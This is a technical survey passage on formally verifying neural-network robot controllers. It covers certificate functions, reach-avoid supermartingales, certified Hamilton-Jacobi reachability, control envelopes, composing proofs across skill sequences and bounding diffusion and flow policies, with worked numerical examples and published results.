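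Continuous-time conditions are harder for a solver because they involve the certificate's gradient as well as its value. Vertovec and colleagues bound both with linear functions over small simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and split any simplex where the result is inconclusive. On one benchmark, their method verified a network with two layers of 64 neurons in 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for the SMT solver dReal. It also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. Their hardest benchmark took three million regions and 36 minutes.

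### A probability bound for unlimited time

A random disturbance may have a small chance of pushing any robot out of any set, and then no useful invariant set exists. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, replace it with a function whose value falls on average. To prove that the robot reaches its target and avoids the unsafe region with probability at least p, a reach-avoid supermartingale V must satisfy:

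- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

To prove the bound, let q be the probability that V climbs to 1/(1 − p) before the robot reaches the target, and stop each run when either happens. Since V never rises on average, its expected value at the stop is at most 1. Since V is never negative, this expected value is also at least q/(1 − p), so q ≤ 1 − p. Each run stops with probability 1 because V falls by at least ε per step on average and cannot go below zero, which limits the expected number of steps to at most 1/ε.

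For example, suppose skill A carries a cup and drops it with probability 1% at each step, and w is uniform on [−0.05, 0.05]. Set V = (x − 1)/3 while the robot holds the cup and V = 8 after a drop. At x = 4, V is 1. The average decrease in V is smallest near the goal boundary, at x = 1.5, where V falls from 0.1667 to an expected 0.1625. All four conditions hold with 1/(1 − p) = 8, so the robot delivers the cup with probability at least 87.5%. The true probability is at least 97%, since the trip takes at most three steps, and a better choice of V would give a higher bound than 87.5%.

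Žikelić and colleagues train V and the policy together. Their verifier checks the fourth condition at grid points, with a margin of τK, where τ is the grid spacing and

K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

Here L_V, L_f and L_π bound how steeply the certificate, the physics and the policy can change. A steeper policy needs a finer grid, so training penalises steepness. Each network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. On three small simulated tasks, the method proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a two-dimensional system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for collision avoidance.

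A second test started with poorly trained policies. The method found no certificate for any task when the policy was frozen. When it could also adjust the policy, it proved bounds of 96.7% on the two-dimensional system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The frozen policies may have been unsafe, so the test does not show that good frozen policies are equally hard to verify. The method can never prove a probability of 1 while an unsafe region exists, because 1/(1 − p) becomes infinite at p = 1. These bounds can be combined across a sequence of skills.

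### Hamilton-Jacobi value functions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the states from which some controller could keep the robot safe. Let g(x) be a function, such as a signed distance, that is negative inside the unsafe region and positive outside it. The value V(t, x) is the lowest g the robot reaches between time t and a final time T, starting from state x, under the best possible commands and the worst possible disturbances. If V is positive, some controller can keep the robot safe until T, whereas if V is negative, the disturbances can force a failure.

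A simple example is a robot approaching a wall at speed v from distance d, with maximum braking a. The farthest from the wall it can stop is d − v²/(2a), and this is the value if the robot has enough time to stop. For a distance of 0.5 m, a speed of 1 m/s and braking of 2 m/s², the value is 0.25 m.

In general, V solves a partial differential equation that runs backwards from V(T, x) = g(x):

∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, with H = max over u, min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w)

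H is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise V against the worst disturbance. The equation takes the minimum of H and zero because a later escape does not cancel an earlier collision. Classical solvers work on a grid, so the time and memory they need grow exponentially with the number of state variables. DeepReach, a method from 2021, instead trains a neural network to satisfy the equation at sampled points.

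The trained network satisfies the equation only approximately. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, turn the remaining error into a guarantee. If the network differs from g by less than ε₁ at the final time, and violates the equation by less than ε₂ everywhere, then its value at time t is within

ε = ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

of the true one. Shifting the zero level by ε in the cautious direction gives a set that certainly contains every dangerous state. The two error bounds must hold at all states and times, so CARe uses dReal in the learn-and-check loop.

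CARe's example is a point with a position and a velocity, moved by a force for one second. The network has a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. dReal certified ε = 0.30 in 1,367 seconds. For 0.27, it found a counterexample within 22 seconds. After three minutes of retraining, the network passed at 0.27 in 2,735 seconds and at 0.243 in 5,537 seconds. At 0.2187, dReal found another counterexample, and further training could not remove it. An error of 0.243 is large here because the function describing the disc of starting states only goes down to −0.5 at the centre. The error also grows by about 0.23 for each additional second, so CARe's guarantee is for a fixed horizon.

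Two papers from November 2026 examine where such errors do harm. *ConDR* (2026) criticizes methods of this kind for enlarging the unsafe set by the size of the worst violation, even if the network is accurate almost everywhere. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) examines kinks in the value function, which occur, for example, where two escape routes are equally good. If a network fits the equation everywhere except at the kinks, its errors there make states look safer than they are. Random training samples almost never land exactly on a kink, so a low training loss doesn't rule out these errors.

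Clement and colleagues start with a neural network that approximates a Hamilton-Jacobi value function, but verify only that it meets the conditions for an invariant set. The network can therefore give a guarantee without a time limit even if it is far from the true value function.

### Proofs from a control envelope

Sometimes control theory already supplies the invariant, and only the network remains to be checked. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a car whose position p must stay positive. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and acts at least every T seconds. A control envelope is a rule that permits a range of commands, in this case every v with p + Tv > 0. Between two decisions, the car moves in a straight line from p towards p + Tv and no further, so its position stays positive, and by induction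 it always will. To verify a network that computes v from p, it is enough to prove that p + T·v(p) > 0 for every p > 0, which doesn't require simulating the car's motion.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) develops the general method. An engineer proves that the envelope is safe, using a logic for programs that contain differential equations, and a theorem prover checks the proof. Software then derives the condition that the network must satisfy. These conditions often contain polynomials, which standard network verifiers cannot handle, so the software replaces them with piecewise linear bounds and checks any apparent counterexample against the exact condition.

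They applied it to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Each network had six hidden layers of 45 neurons, and the envelope came from earlier work on collision avoidance. For an intruder in level flight, they examined eight cases, one for each previous advisory. If that advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", the network's next advice was provably safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six cases were unsafe. For each of these, the tool took four to five and a half hours and listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network reverses an earlier instruction to climb and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. The two proofs do not extend to intruders that climb or descend, and the researchers found counterexamples for those intruders too. The analysis also leaves out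 "clear of conflict" advisories.

Prebet and colleagues proved a similar envelope for driving in a single highway lane, with varying reaction times and braking power. Both neural controllers they trained in the supplied simulator violated the envelope. They attribute the violations partly to differences between the simulator and the written specification.

### Choosing between the methods

The table compares these methods with reachable sets and finite models. It gives the number of state variables reached so far in published, fully checked examples with neural networks, which is a rough guide rather than a hard limit.

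| Method | Requirement | Time covered | State variables | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | Reach-avoid | Fixed | Up to 12 | Model, starting set |
| Finite model | Any temporal-logic formula | Unlimited | 2–6 | Model, cells |
| Barrier function | Stay safe | Unlimited | 2–6 | Model |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale | Reach-avoid, with probability p | Unlimited | About 2 | Model, noise distribution |
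| Hamilton-Jacobi with certified error | Safety under the best control | Fixed | 2 | Model |
| Control envelope | What the envelope guarantees | Unlimited | 3 | Envelope and its proof |

Manganaris and colleagues rate certificate functions as more scalable than the other two main families, reachability and finite models, and add that they need no explicit model of the robot. Both points are true of training, which can use recorded runs. But the solver that proves a trained function valid needs a model, and in the examples above it handles at most six state variables. Abate argues that certificates may avoid the explosion in the number of cells because they don't require building a graph. Vertovec and colleagues used three million regions, which suggests that part of this explosion still occurs when checking a certificate, although small regions are needed mainly where a condition only just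 holds.

Each kind of requirement also needs its own set of certificate conditions. Abate lists supermartingale conditions for recurring goals and for temporal logic in general, so the theory covers the same range of requirements as finite models do. The worked examples with neural controllers still mostly concern safety and reaching a target.

Reachable sets and an invariant set work well together for a skill that must finish and then hold still. A reachability tool can prove that the repaired version of skill A is within 0.2 of x = 1 after five steps from anywhere in [2, 4]. The interval [0.8, 1.2] is invariant, which takes one more step to check. The robot therefore arrives within five steps and can wait there for skill B as long as necessary.

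## Proving a sequence of skills from proofs of each skill

The longest complete reachability proofs for neural controllers cover 50 control steps, and a robot that tidies a kitchen needs thousands. Engineers can get around this limit by proving each skill separately and then showing that the proofs fit together. Let E_k be the entry set of skill k and X_k its exit set. The proof for that skill has to establish the following:

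From every state in E_k, under every permitted disturbance, skill k stops in X_k within T_k steps and never enters the unsafe region.

Under the entry-exit rule, if X_k lies inside E_(k+1) for every skill but the last, then from any state in E_1 the robot ends in X_n after at most T_1 + … + T_n steps and stays out of the unsafe region throughout. The proof is a short induction, because each skill stops in a state that the next skill's proof covers. Roboticists often picture a skill as a funnel whose wide mouth is the entry set and whose narrow spout is the exit set, so the rule requires each spout to fit into the next mouth.

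Suppose skill B works from any position in [0.9, 1.25]. Skill A starts from a position x in [2, 4] and, when x > 1, moves the robot from x to x' = 0.5x + 0.5 + w, where |w| ≤ 0.05. Whether skill A leaves the robot in [0.9, 1.25] depends on when it stops.

| Skill A stops | Exit states (rounded) | Inside [0.9, 1.25]? |
|---|---|---|
| when x ≤ 1.3 | [1.1, 1.3] | No |
| when x ≤ 1.2 | [1.05, 1.2] | Yes |
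| after 4 steps | [0.97, 1.28] | No |
| after 5 steps | [0.92, 1.19] | Yes |
| after 6 steps | [0.87, 1.15] | No |

For the threshold 1.3, the last position before stopping is above 1.3, so the next is above 0.65 + 0.5 − 0.05 = 1.1. The failure of this handover is not a result of loose bounds, because a robot that starts at 2 can move to 1.5 and then, with a push of 0.05, to 1.3, where skill A stops and skill B has no proof. With the threshold 1.2, the worst run from x = 4 passes through 2.55, 1.825, 1.463 and 1.281 and stops at 1.191, on the fifth step. The threshold cannot be as low as 1.1, because a robot under a steady push of +0.05 never reaches it.

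Some robots have to wait between skills. The repaired version of skill A can hold the robot in [0.8, 1.2], but part of that interval lies outside skill B's entry set. Since [0.9, 4] is also invariant, the robot is in [0.9, 1.2] after five steps and stays there. Skill B can therefore take over at any time from then on.

An engineer can fix the entry and exit sets in advance, as a contract for each skill, or compute them in sequence, starting skill B's analysis from the set where skill A's ended. Contracts let the engineer reuse the same proofs for every order of skills. Ten skills can form 5,040 sequences of four different skills, but checking them all takes only ten proofs and 90 comparisons between exit and entry sets. Computing the sets in sequence avoids guessing good ones, but the result holds only for one order and one starting set.

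For a real arm, the sets must cover the full state, including anything an earlier skill has moved and any commands left over from an unfinished action chunk.

### Handovers in a simulated kitchen

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, measured how often skills succeed in sequence when nothing checks the handovers between them. They used π0.5, a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands, with its weights unchanged. In a simulated kitchen, they tested 64 ordered pairs of skills whose goals involve different objects or parts, with ten handovers per pair. The skills succeeded 98.0% of the time on average when they ran alone, but the second skill succeeded 14.2% of the time when it started where the first had stopped.

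They then replayed the same 640 handovers with different changes before the second skill began.

| Change before the second skill | Success | Collisions with leftover objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | not stated |
| Arm returns to its home pose | 82.8% | 17.8% |
| Arm returns home, leftover objects hidden from the camera | 84.5% | 17.0% |
| Arm returns home, leftover objects put back | 92.8% | 2.0% |

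Most of the loss came from the arm's position. Each skill had learned to start from the home pose, so its real entry set contains few of the poses in which other skills stop. Returning the arm to the home pose works as a funnel between any two skills, but only for the arm's own coordinates, so a drawer that the previous skill left open stays open.

Hiding an earlier skill's leftovers, such as an open drawer, from the camera hardly helped, and the small gain could be due to chance. The policy repeated its usual motion and hit the drawer whether or not the drawer was visible. After "open the middle drawer", the skill "push the plate" failed in all ten trials even when the arm had returned to its home position, but it succeeded in all ten once the researchers closed the drawer. "Turn on the stove" succeeded in all ten trials with the drawer open. Of the nine skills that could follow, five succeeded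 at most four times with the drawer open, and three succeeded at least nine times.

Zhang and colleagues use this rigidity to estimate part of each skill's entry set. They run a skill alone, keep 37 to 89 successful runs, and record which one-centimetre cubes of space the arm, gripper and carried object pass through. If a leftover object occupies a cube that the skill sweeps in at least 5% of those runs, they count the handover as blocked. When they ranked handovers by the amount of overlap, a colliding handover came above a harmless one about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

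A short program then closes the drawer before the next skill starts. It succeeded in 138 of 140 attempts, while the policy succeeded in 1 of 280 when instructed to close the drawer. On 128 sequences of three or four skills that involved a drawer, choosing a good order and making such repairs raised success to 93.8%, from 29.7% with a random order in which the arm returned home between skills.

The recorded volume is an estimate, not a proof. If the arm never entered a cube in 37 runs, it may still enter that cube in up to 7.8% of future runs, at 95% confidence, assuming those runs start from similar states. The data cover only one policy in one simulated kitchen, and other policies' success rates may fall more or less at a handover. The measurements do show that a skill's success rate in isolation can be almost useless for predicting whether a sequence will succeed.

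### When symbols match but states do not

Task planners usually work with symbols, the preconditions and effects listed in a skill library. A plan is valid on paper if every precondition, such as "gripper empty", holds when its skill starts. To turn such a plan into a proof, one needs a link between the symbols and the robot's states. Let S(p) be the set of all states in which the facts p are true. The symbolic model is sound if every skill k satisfies two conditions:

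- S(preconditions of k) lies inside E_k.
- Every state in which k stops satisfies the facts that the planner assumes afterwards, including the facts it assumes k has left alone.

If the planner's facts after skill A include skill B's preconditions, then every exit state of A lies in S(preconditions of B), and therefore in E_B. By the entry-exit rule, the separate proofs of A and B then give a proof of A followed by B.

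Matching names alone does not ensure this. Suppose "near" means that x is within 0.3 of 1, and is both an effect of skill A and a precondition of skill B. The symbols match, but S(near) is [0.7, 1.3], and skill B has no proof at 0.8 or 1.28. Redefining "near" as [0.9, 1.25] makes the model sound, provided skill A stops at 1.2.

"Drawer open" has the same problem because it is true both of a drawer pulled out by a hand's width and of one pulled out completely. In the kitchen experiment, a natural list of preconditions for "push the plate" would not mention the drawer, which would break the first condition. Adding the precondition "drawer closed" to every skill would be safe but would block skills such as turning on the stove, which work whether the drawer is open or closed. The missing information is geometric and specific to one policy because it concerns the path the policy's arm takes.

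Some methods learn their symbols instead. *SkillWrapper* (2025), for example, uses a foundation model to propose predicates from images of a robot's own attempts. Each predicate predicts whether a skill will work, based on past successes and failures. Proving that prediction would also require showing that the skill succeeds in every state where the predicate evaluates to true, including states unlike any in the data.

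General-purpose models are weaker still at this prediction. Zhang and colleagues asked three vision-language models whether the next skill was ready to start, using images or written rules. Across 429 handovers, the best model ranked a handover that would succeed above one that would fail in 79% of pairs. A small model based on the measured volumes, with some failures in its training data, did so in 90%. The best vision-language model flagged nearly every skill as blocked by the open drawer, even the one for the stove.

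### Carrying a reachable set from one skill to the next

Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022), in *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, compute the sets along the way and search for a workable order at the same time. Their method starts with a library of trained networks, each meant to drive the robot to one region, and a task in temporal logic that a finite run can complete. It then works as follows:

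1. Translate the formula into an automaton whose final state means "task complete".
2. Treat each transition of the automaton as a reach-avoid problem, such as "reach region 2 while avoiding regions 3 and 4".
3. Compute reachable sets under a suitable network until one lies entirely inside the region to be reached, with all earlier sets outside the forbidden ones.
4. Use that last set as the starting set for the next transition, and back up if no network works.

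The result is a hard guarantee for every state in the original starting set. It specifies which networks to run and for how many steps, as in the "after 5 steps" row of the table for skill A. The published version assumes linear dynamics without disturbance.

The tests used a simulated drone with six state variables and networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons. In the first task, the drone had to visit two regions in any order while avoiding two obstacles. The method proved a sequence of three steps with one network and three with the other. In the second task, one of the two networks had learned from only 100 examples. The method could not prove that the drone would reach the region with this network, so it switched to the better-trained one, with which the drone reached the region in six steps. The third task required the drone to reach region 1 before region 2, but its path to region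 1 crossed region 2, so the search correctly returned no plan. The proofs do not cover the drone's motion between steps.

A safe sequence may exist even when the search fails to find one. The computed sets may be too large, and the algorithm keeps the first network that works for a transition even if another would leave the robot better placed for the next one. Long tasks can also require a lot of computation, because the starting set for a stage depends on how the robot got there, so the method makes a separate copy of each automaton state for every path that leads to it.

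The same group extended the idea to robots whose dynamics are available only as a simulator. In *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) sample 600,000 states from the current set, simulate one step from each, wrap the results in a convex hull and enlarge it by a margin of 0.03. In their setting, each enlarged hull contains the true reachable set with probability at least 0.9996. A simulated task for a wheeled robot took 33 steps, so the probability that all 33 hulls contain the true reachable sets is at least 0.9996^33 ≈ 0.987.

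This figure bounds the probability that all 33 computed sets are correct, not the robot's failure rate. If they are all correct, every run from the starting region succeeds; otherwise, the result guarantees nothing. Sampling only 50,000 states cut the computation from 66 seconds to 12, but it required a margin of 0.1, and the sets enlarged by that margin overlapped an obstacle.

Wang and colleagues also tried a 43-step plan on a real robot, with a computed bound of 0.983. All 11 runs completed the task, although some paths left the computed sets slightly, probably because of errors in localisation and in the model. When they put oil on one wheel, the robot went far outside the sets and hit an obstacle. The proof did not cover this case, because it assumed a disturbance of at most 0.002 per step.

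### Multiplying success probabilities

The entry-exit rule also extends to skills that succeed only with some probability. Suppose that from every state in E_k, skill k safely reaches X_k with probability at least p_k, and that each exit set lies inside the next entry set as before. The sequence then succeeds with probability at least p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n. For five skills with p_k = 0.98, this lower bound is 0.98^5 ≈ 0.904.

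Skill B's 0.98 success probability must hold from every state in its entry set [0.9, 1.25], not just on average. Suppose B always fails from positions between 1.184 and 1.191, which make up 2% of the set, and always succeeds from the rest. Its average is still 98%, but without disturbance, a robot that starts skill A at x = 4 always stops at 1.1875, where B fails. The sequence therefore never succeeds from x = 4, even though A always succeeds.

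The product also assumes that the state captures everything the two skills share. A worn gripper pad makes several skills fail together, so the pad's condition must either be part of the state or fall within the range each bound covers.

Long sequences need very reliable skills. To reach 95% overall, each of five skills must succeed at least 99.0% of the time, and each of twenty at least 99.7%. A simple way to show that five skills each reach 99%, with 95% confidence in all five claims together, requires 459 runs per skill without a failure. These claims cover only each skill's average success rate over the tested starting states.

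Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built a training method around this rule. Before training, a designer specifies an entry set, an exit set and a time limit for each skill. The sets must be composable, meaning each exit set lies entirely inside or entirely outside each entry set. A small high-level model then has one action per skill. Skill c leads to the next decision point with probability p_c and to a failure state with probability 1 − p_c. Neary and colleagues prove that if every p_c is a lower bound on skill c's chance of success from every state in its entry set, the robot's chance of completing the task is at least as high as in the model.

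They also use the model in reverse to set training targets for the individual skills. Given a target such as 95% for the whole task, an optimiser finds the least demanding set of skill targets p_c that achieves it. If a skill still misses its target after using up its training budget, the optimiser searches for a different route.

In a simulated labyrinth with 1,600 states, where 10% of moves went wrong at random, the first plan led through two rooms with lava. One skill in that plan had a target success probability of 0.97 but never got beyond 0.88. The method then switched to a detour with five new skills, each with a target of 0.99, for a combined probability of 0.99^5, or just over 0.95. Training took fewer than two million steps, compared with about thirty million for a single policy that learned the entire task. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the skills,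 because the designer had already supplied their entry and exit sets.

The theorem is proven, but the success rates in the experiments are only estimates. Neary and colleagues averaged each rate over 300 runs from randomly chosen entry states, whereas the theorem requires the lowest rate across those states. The estimates are also subject to sampling error. Three failures in 300 runs would give an estimate of 0.99, but that result is also consistent with a true rate of 0.974, at which five such skills would all succeed only 88% of the time. These gaps did little harm in the experiments, where the model's predictions closely matched the measured success of the whole task.

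### Certificates on a graph of subtasks

A reach-avoid supermartingale, the certificate whose value falls on average until the robot arrives, gives a bound that holds from every starting state, as the product rule requires. CLAPS, the method in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023), uses one such certificate per subtask.

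CLAPS represents the task as a graph without loops. Each node is a region of the state space, and each edge is a reach-avoid subtask from one region to another. The region at the end of one edge is also the starting region of the next, so the exit and entry sets match by construction. The algorithm visits the nodes in order and trains a policy and a certificate for each useful edge. It then gives every node the best value it can find:

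P(v) = max over edges (u, v) of p(u, v) · P(u), with P(start) = 1

Nodes that the robot cannot reach with the required probability are not worth extending, so CLAPS skips the edges that leave them.

Since small losses multiply, Žikelić and colleagues also improved the bound itself. Their earlier result guarantees success with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, where λ is the certificate's minimum value in the unsafe region. The new bound is

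1 − γ^N / λ

where γ < 1 is the factor by which the certificate shrinks on average at each step, and N is a number of steps in which the robot cannot yet have reached the unsafe region. The certificate starts at 1 or below and can rise only by a limited amount per step, so N is roughly λ − 1 divided by that amount. For γ = 0.99, λ = 100 and the step size of their test problem, the bound on failure falls from 1% to under 0.15%. Over five skills, that raises the guarantee from 95% to about 99%. Sudden failures get no such benefit. If a robot can drop a cup at any moment, the certificate may jump to its unsafe value in one step, and then N is 0.

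The test was a square of nine rooms with noisy motion, two state variables and walls that the robot must not touch. A single policy for the whole route sometimes hit a wall, and CLAPS could not find a certificate for it. With subtasks, the method proved a route made up of three policies. The proved bounds for individual edges included 75.1% from the first room to the second, 71.4% from the second to the third, and 57.7% directly from the first to the third. Going through the second room gives 0.751 × 0.714 ≈ 0.536, which is lower than the direct edge's 0.577, which is why the algorithm compares paths.

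These bounds are low for a robot, and three edges in sequence, each with a 75% bound, would guarantee a success rate of only 42%. Simulated runs of the final three policies never touched a wall, so the true success rate is probably much higher than the bound. Each subtask had a four-hour limit, and some edges still had no proof when time ran out. Like any supermartingale proof, CLAPS needs a known model of the motion and noise, but the motion can be nonlinear.

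### Learned models of rooms

A skill may be too large to analyse, and its surroundings may be known only through a simulator. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, handle this case by learning a small finite model along with each skill. Their robot moves through a map of rooms, and each skill takes it out of a room through a particular door while avoiding moving obstacles. During training, a network learns to assign every real state to one of finitely many abstract states, and the skill chooses its actions based only on the abstract state. A planner then combines the room models into a model of the whole map.

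The error measure L is the average difference, over the states that the skill visits, between the real and the modelled probabilities of the next abstract state. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the values of the skill in the real room and in the model differ by at most

L / (r(1 − γ))

where r is the fraction of steps at which an episode restarts and γ is a discount factor, so that success after i steps counts as γ^i. Simulated runs give an estimate of L, with a stated confidence that the true value is not much larger.

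The formula can require extreme accuracy. If episodes last 100 steps on average and γ is 0.99, then r(1 − γ) is 0.0001. Keeping the difference below 0.05 then requires L below 0.000005, and confirming this at 95% confidence with the paper's sampling bound would take about 60 billion simulated steps. The guarantee also concerns an average over visited states, so a skill may do much worse from states in its entry set that it rarely starts from. This matters less for the planner's route if the robot enters rooms the way the model assumes.

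In the case study, a grid world with moving obstacles, a standard reinforcement-learning method never learned to reach a distant target. The combination of skills and planner reached it with high probability. The observed success was close to the model's prediction, so the learned models seem to be more accurate than the worst case in the formula.

### Branches, loops and the skill selector

Real tasks rarely follow a fixed list of skills, because the next step should depend on whether the last skill succeeded, failed or timed out. The entry-exit rule extends to such branches if every state in which a skill may stop, for any reason, lies in the entry set of some skill that can follow. For example, if a failed grasp leaves the mug upright, the robot may try the same grasp again. If the mug can fall over, the library also needs a skill that works on a mug lying on its side.

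Loops between skills don't compromise safety. If skill A's exit set lies inside skill B's entry set and B's lies inside A's, the robot can alternate between them forever without entering the unsafe region. If the task has to finish, the proof must also rule out endless looping, for example with a counter that decreases at every handover. Probability bounds can also help. If a grasp succeeds with probability at least 0.8 from every state in its entry set, and every failure leaves the robot in that set, then the robot succeeds within three attempts with probability at least 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

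Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues applied the rule to sequences of any length in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021). To control a simulated racing car guided by LiDAR, they trained a separate network for each of five kinds of track segment, such as a straight section or a turn. They verified each network in its own segment and checked the transitions between segments. Five kinds of segment allow at most 25 transitions, and the proof covers tracks of any length built from these segments. The track determines which skill comes next, whereas a robot with a task in temporal logic can choose its own order. The proof also assumes deterministic dynamics, as Žikelić and colleagues point out.

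In many learned policies, a network selects the next skill. Let D be the set of states in which the selector may have to choose, which consists of the starting states and all exit sets. A hard guarantee for the whole policy needs two facts about the selector:

- For every state in D, the selected skill has that state in its entry set.
- The selections make progress. For example, one can assign each decision point a whole number that falls with every completed skill and reaches zero only at the goal.

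Checking the entry sets is the kind of classification problem that network verifiers handle well. The verifier must prove that, throughout skill A's exit set [1.05, 1.2], skill B scores higher than every skill without a proof there. The selector runs only once per skill, so errors do not build up as they do in a controller's feedback loop. With composable sets the check is even simpler, because all states in one exit set allow the same skills. The choice of skill then needs to depend only on which exit set the robot is in, so a short table can replace the network.

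Many selectors sample from a probability distribution that gives every skill a nonzero chance. Such a selector fails the entry-set condition unless the software removes all skills without a proof before the selector chooses. With that restriction, safety does not depend on the selector, so even a very large vision-language model can be used. Progress still depends on the selector, since a badly trained one could switch between two safe skills until the battery is empty.

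The selector may also need memory. Delgrange and colleagues give the example of a room with four doors and one dangerous spot. Every skill runs into that spot when the robot enters through certain doors, so the right choice of skill depends on which door it used. They prove that remembering the previous room is enough in their setting. Under the entry-exit rule, each door leads to its own exit set, and treating the room as a single symbol would hide the difference.

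Finally, the robot has to detect when a skill is finished. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the labyrinth method to policies that see only camera images, and the theorem still holds. But it assumes that some mechanism ends each skill exactly when the robot reaches the exit set. A camera-based detector would need its own proof, and the sets determine how accurate it must be. If the detector is meant to stop skill A at 1.2 but can be off by more than 0.05, the robot may stop beyond 1.25, where skill B has no proof.

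## Direct verification of diffusion and flow policies

A proof for a skill, alone or in a sequence, starts from bounds on the commands that its controller can issue. The standard bounding methods apply in principle to diffusion and flow-matching policies, because a policy with a fixed sampler is an ordinary function of the observation and the noise, but the resulting bounds are usually too wide to prove anything. Researchers have proved a few properties of small generative planners and policies, mostly by changing the policy to make it easier to verify.

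### Large networks, used several times

The closed-loop tools in the earlier sections handle controllers with about a thousand neurons. *STEP* (2026), a method for speeding up diffusion policies, lists four recent generative policies with 252 to 293 million parameters each. If a policy makes ten passes through its network, a verifier has to bound a computation ten times as deep as the network.

Repeating the flow step also loosens the computed bounds. Each step adds a correction to the current chunk A, and that correction depends on A. In the earlier one-dimensional example, half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the right (+1) and half on the left (−1). With four steps, the last one computes A + (tanh(12A) − A), which equals tanh(12A). If A lies in [0.1, 1.6], the result lies in [0.83, 1.00]. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of A as unrelated and gives [−0.67, 2.50], which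 includes the obstacle at 0. A zonotope avoids this loss if it uses the same unknowns for A in both places, but every neuron whose input range crosses zero still adds error in every pass.

*STEP* shows how far bounds can exceed the amplification seen in practice. It estimates how strongly one pass could amplify a change in its input by multiplying the largest weight-matrix norms from four parts of the network. For six image-based policies, the estimates range from about a million to a hundred million, while the largest amplification observed on validation data was between 132 and 405. A valid bound would have to account for every layer, so it would probably be even larger. *STEP* also found that a denoising pass typically left 63% to 90% of the error in a chunk. Real denoising thus seems to pull nearby chunks together, while the computed sets grow. *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models*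 (2025) warns that the amplification bound can explode over many steps unless each step's bound is at most 1, and that some layers of a common diffusion network have no global bound. Attention, layer normalisation and smooth activations, which are common in these networks, make the problem worse.

With infinitely many steps, a flow policy becomes a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), a differential equation whose right-hand side is a network. Reachability tools already handle differential equations. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) combines zonotope methods for the continuous part with star sets for ordinary layers before and after it. The paper's tool supports convolutions, batch normalisation and common activations, but the published list does not include attention or layer normalisation.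 A proof about the differential equation doesn't automatically transfer to a policy that takes a few steps. In the obstacle example, the exact equation carries every positive noise sample to +1, while a single step carries every sample to 0. The proof would also need to bound the error from taking finitely many steps.

### Distinct actions and the gap between them

If the noise in the obstacle example lies in [−4, 4], the exact set of outputs of the four-step policy is practically [−1, 1], which includes a head-on collision. Tighter bounds cannot exclude this collision, because a continuous function maps a connected set of noise samples to a connected set of actions. If some samples send the robot left and others send it right, some samples in between must produce every action in between. For this policy, noise between −0.05 and 0.05 gives an action within 0.5 of the obstacle's centre, and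 4% of Gaussian samples fall in that range.

Splitting the noise separates the two routes. Samples in [0.1, 4] give actions in [0.80, 1.00], and samples in [−4, −0.1] give actions in [−1.00, −0.80]. If the software redraws the 8% of samples between −0.1 and 0.1, the policy provably avoids the obstacle. This split is easy with one noise number, but with 70, the border between "left" and "right" may be a curved surface in 70 dimensions, and following it closely would take an enormous number of boxes.

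The problem may arise less often than the usual argument for generative policies suggests. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) sampled actions in states chosen to be ambiguous, such as one with a T-shaped block that the robot could push around from either side. In each state, the actions formed a single cluster. They also replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples, which should fail badly if the policy had learned separate routes. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on the block, from 99% to 97% in a kitchen and from 80% to 76% on hanging a tool. But when Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) ran a policy on an obstacle course with 300 different noise vectors in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, the robot took several clearly different routes.

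### Bounding, truncating or fixing the noise

How much a limit on Gaussian noise leaves out depends on how many numbers the policy draws. Consider a policy whose chunk has 70 numbers (seven commands for each of ten steps) and which draws a new sample 50 times in an episode. The episode uses 3,500 Gaussian numbers. Each one falls more than 4 standard deviations from zero with probability 0.0000633, so the chance that at least one does is

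1 − (1 − 0.0000633)^3500 ≈ 0.20

A proof for noise between −4 and 4 therefore leaves out a fifth of all episodes. Raising the limit to 6 standard deviations reduces that share to about 7 in a million. But it also makes each side of the input box 1.5 times as long, which multiplies the box's volume by 1.5^70, or about two trillion.

Nearly all of that volume is noise that almost never occurs. A sample of 70 Gaussian numbers typically has length 8.4, while the corners of the larger box are 50 away from the origin. A ball of radius 12.2 contains all 50 samples with the same probability as the box. CROWN-style linear bounds can be computed directly over a ball, and they are often much tighter when the output depends on many noise numbers at once.

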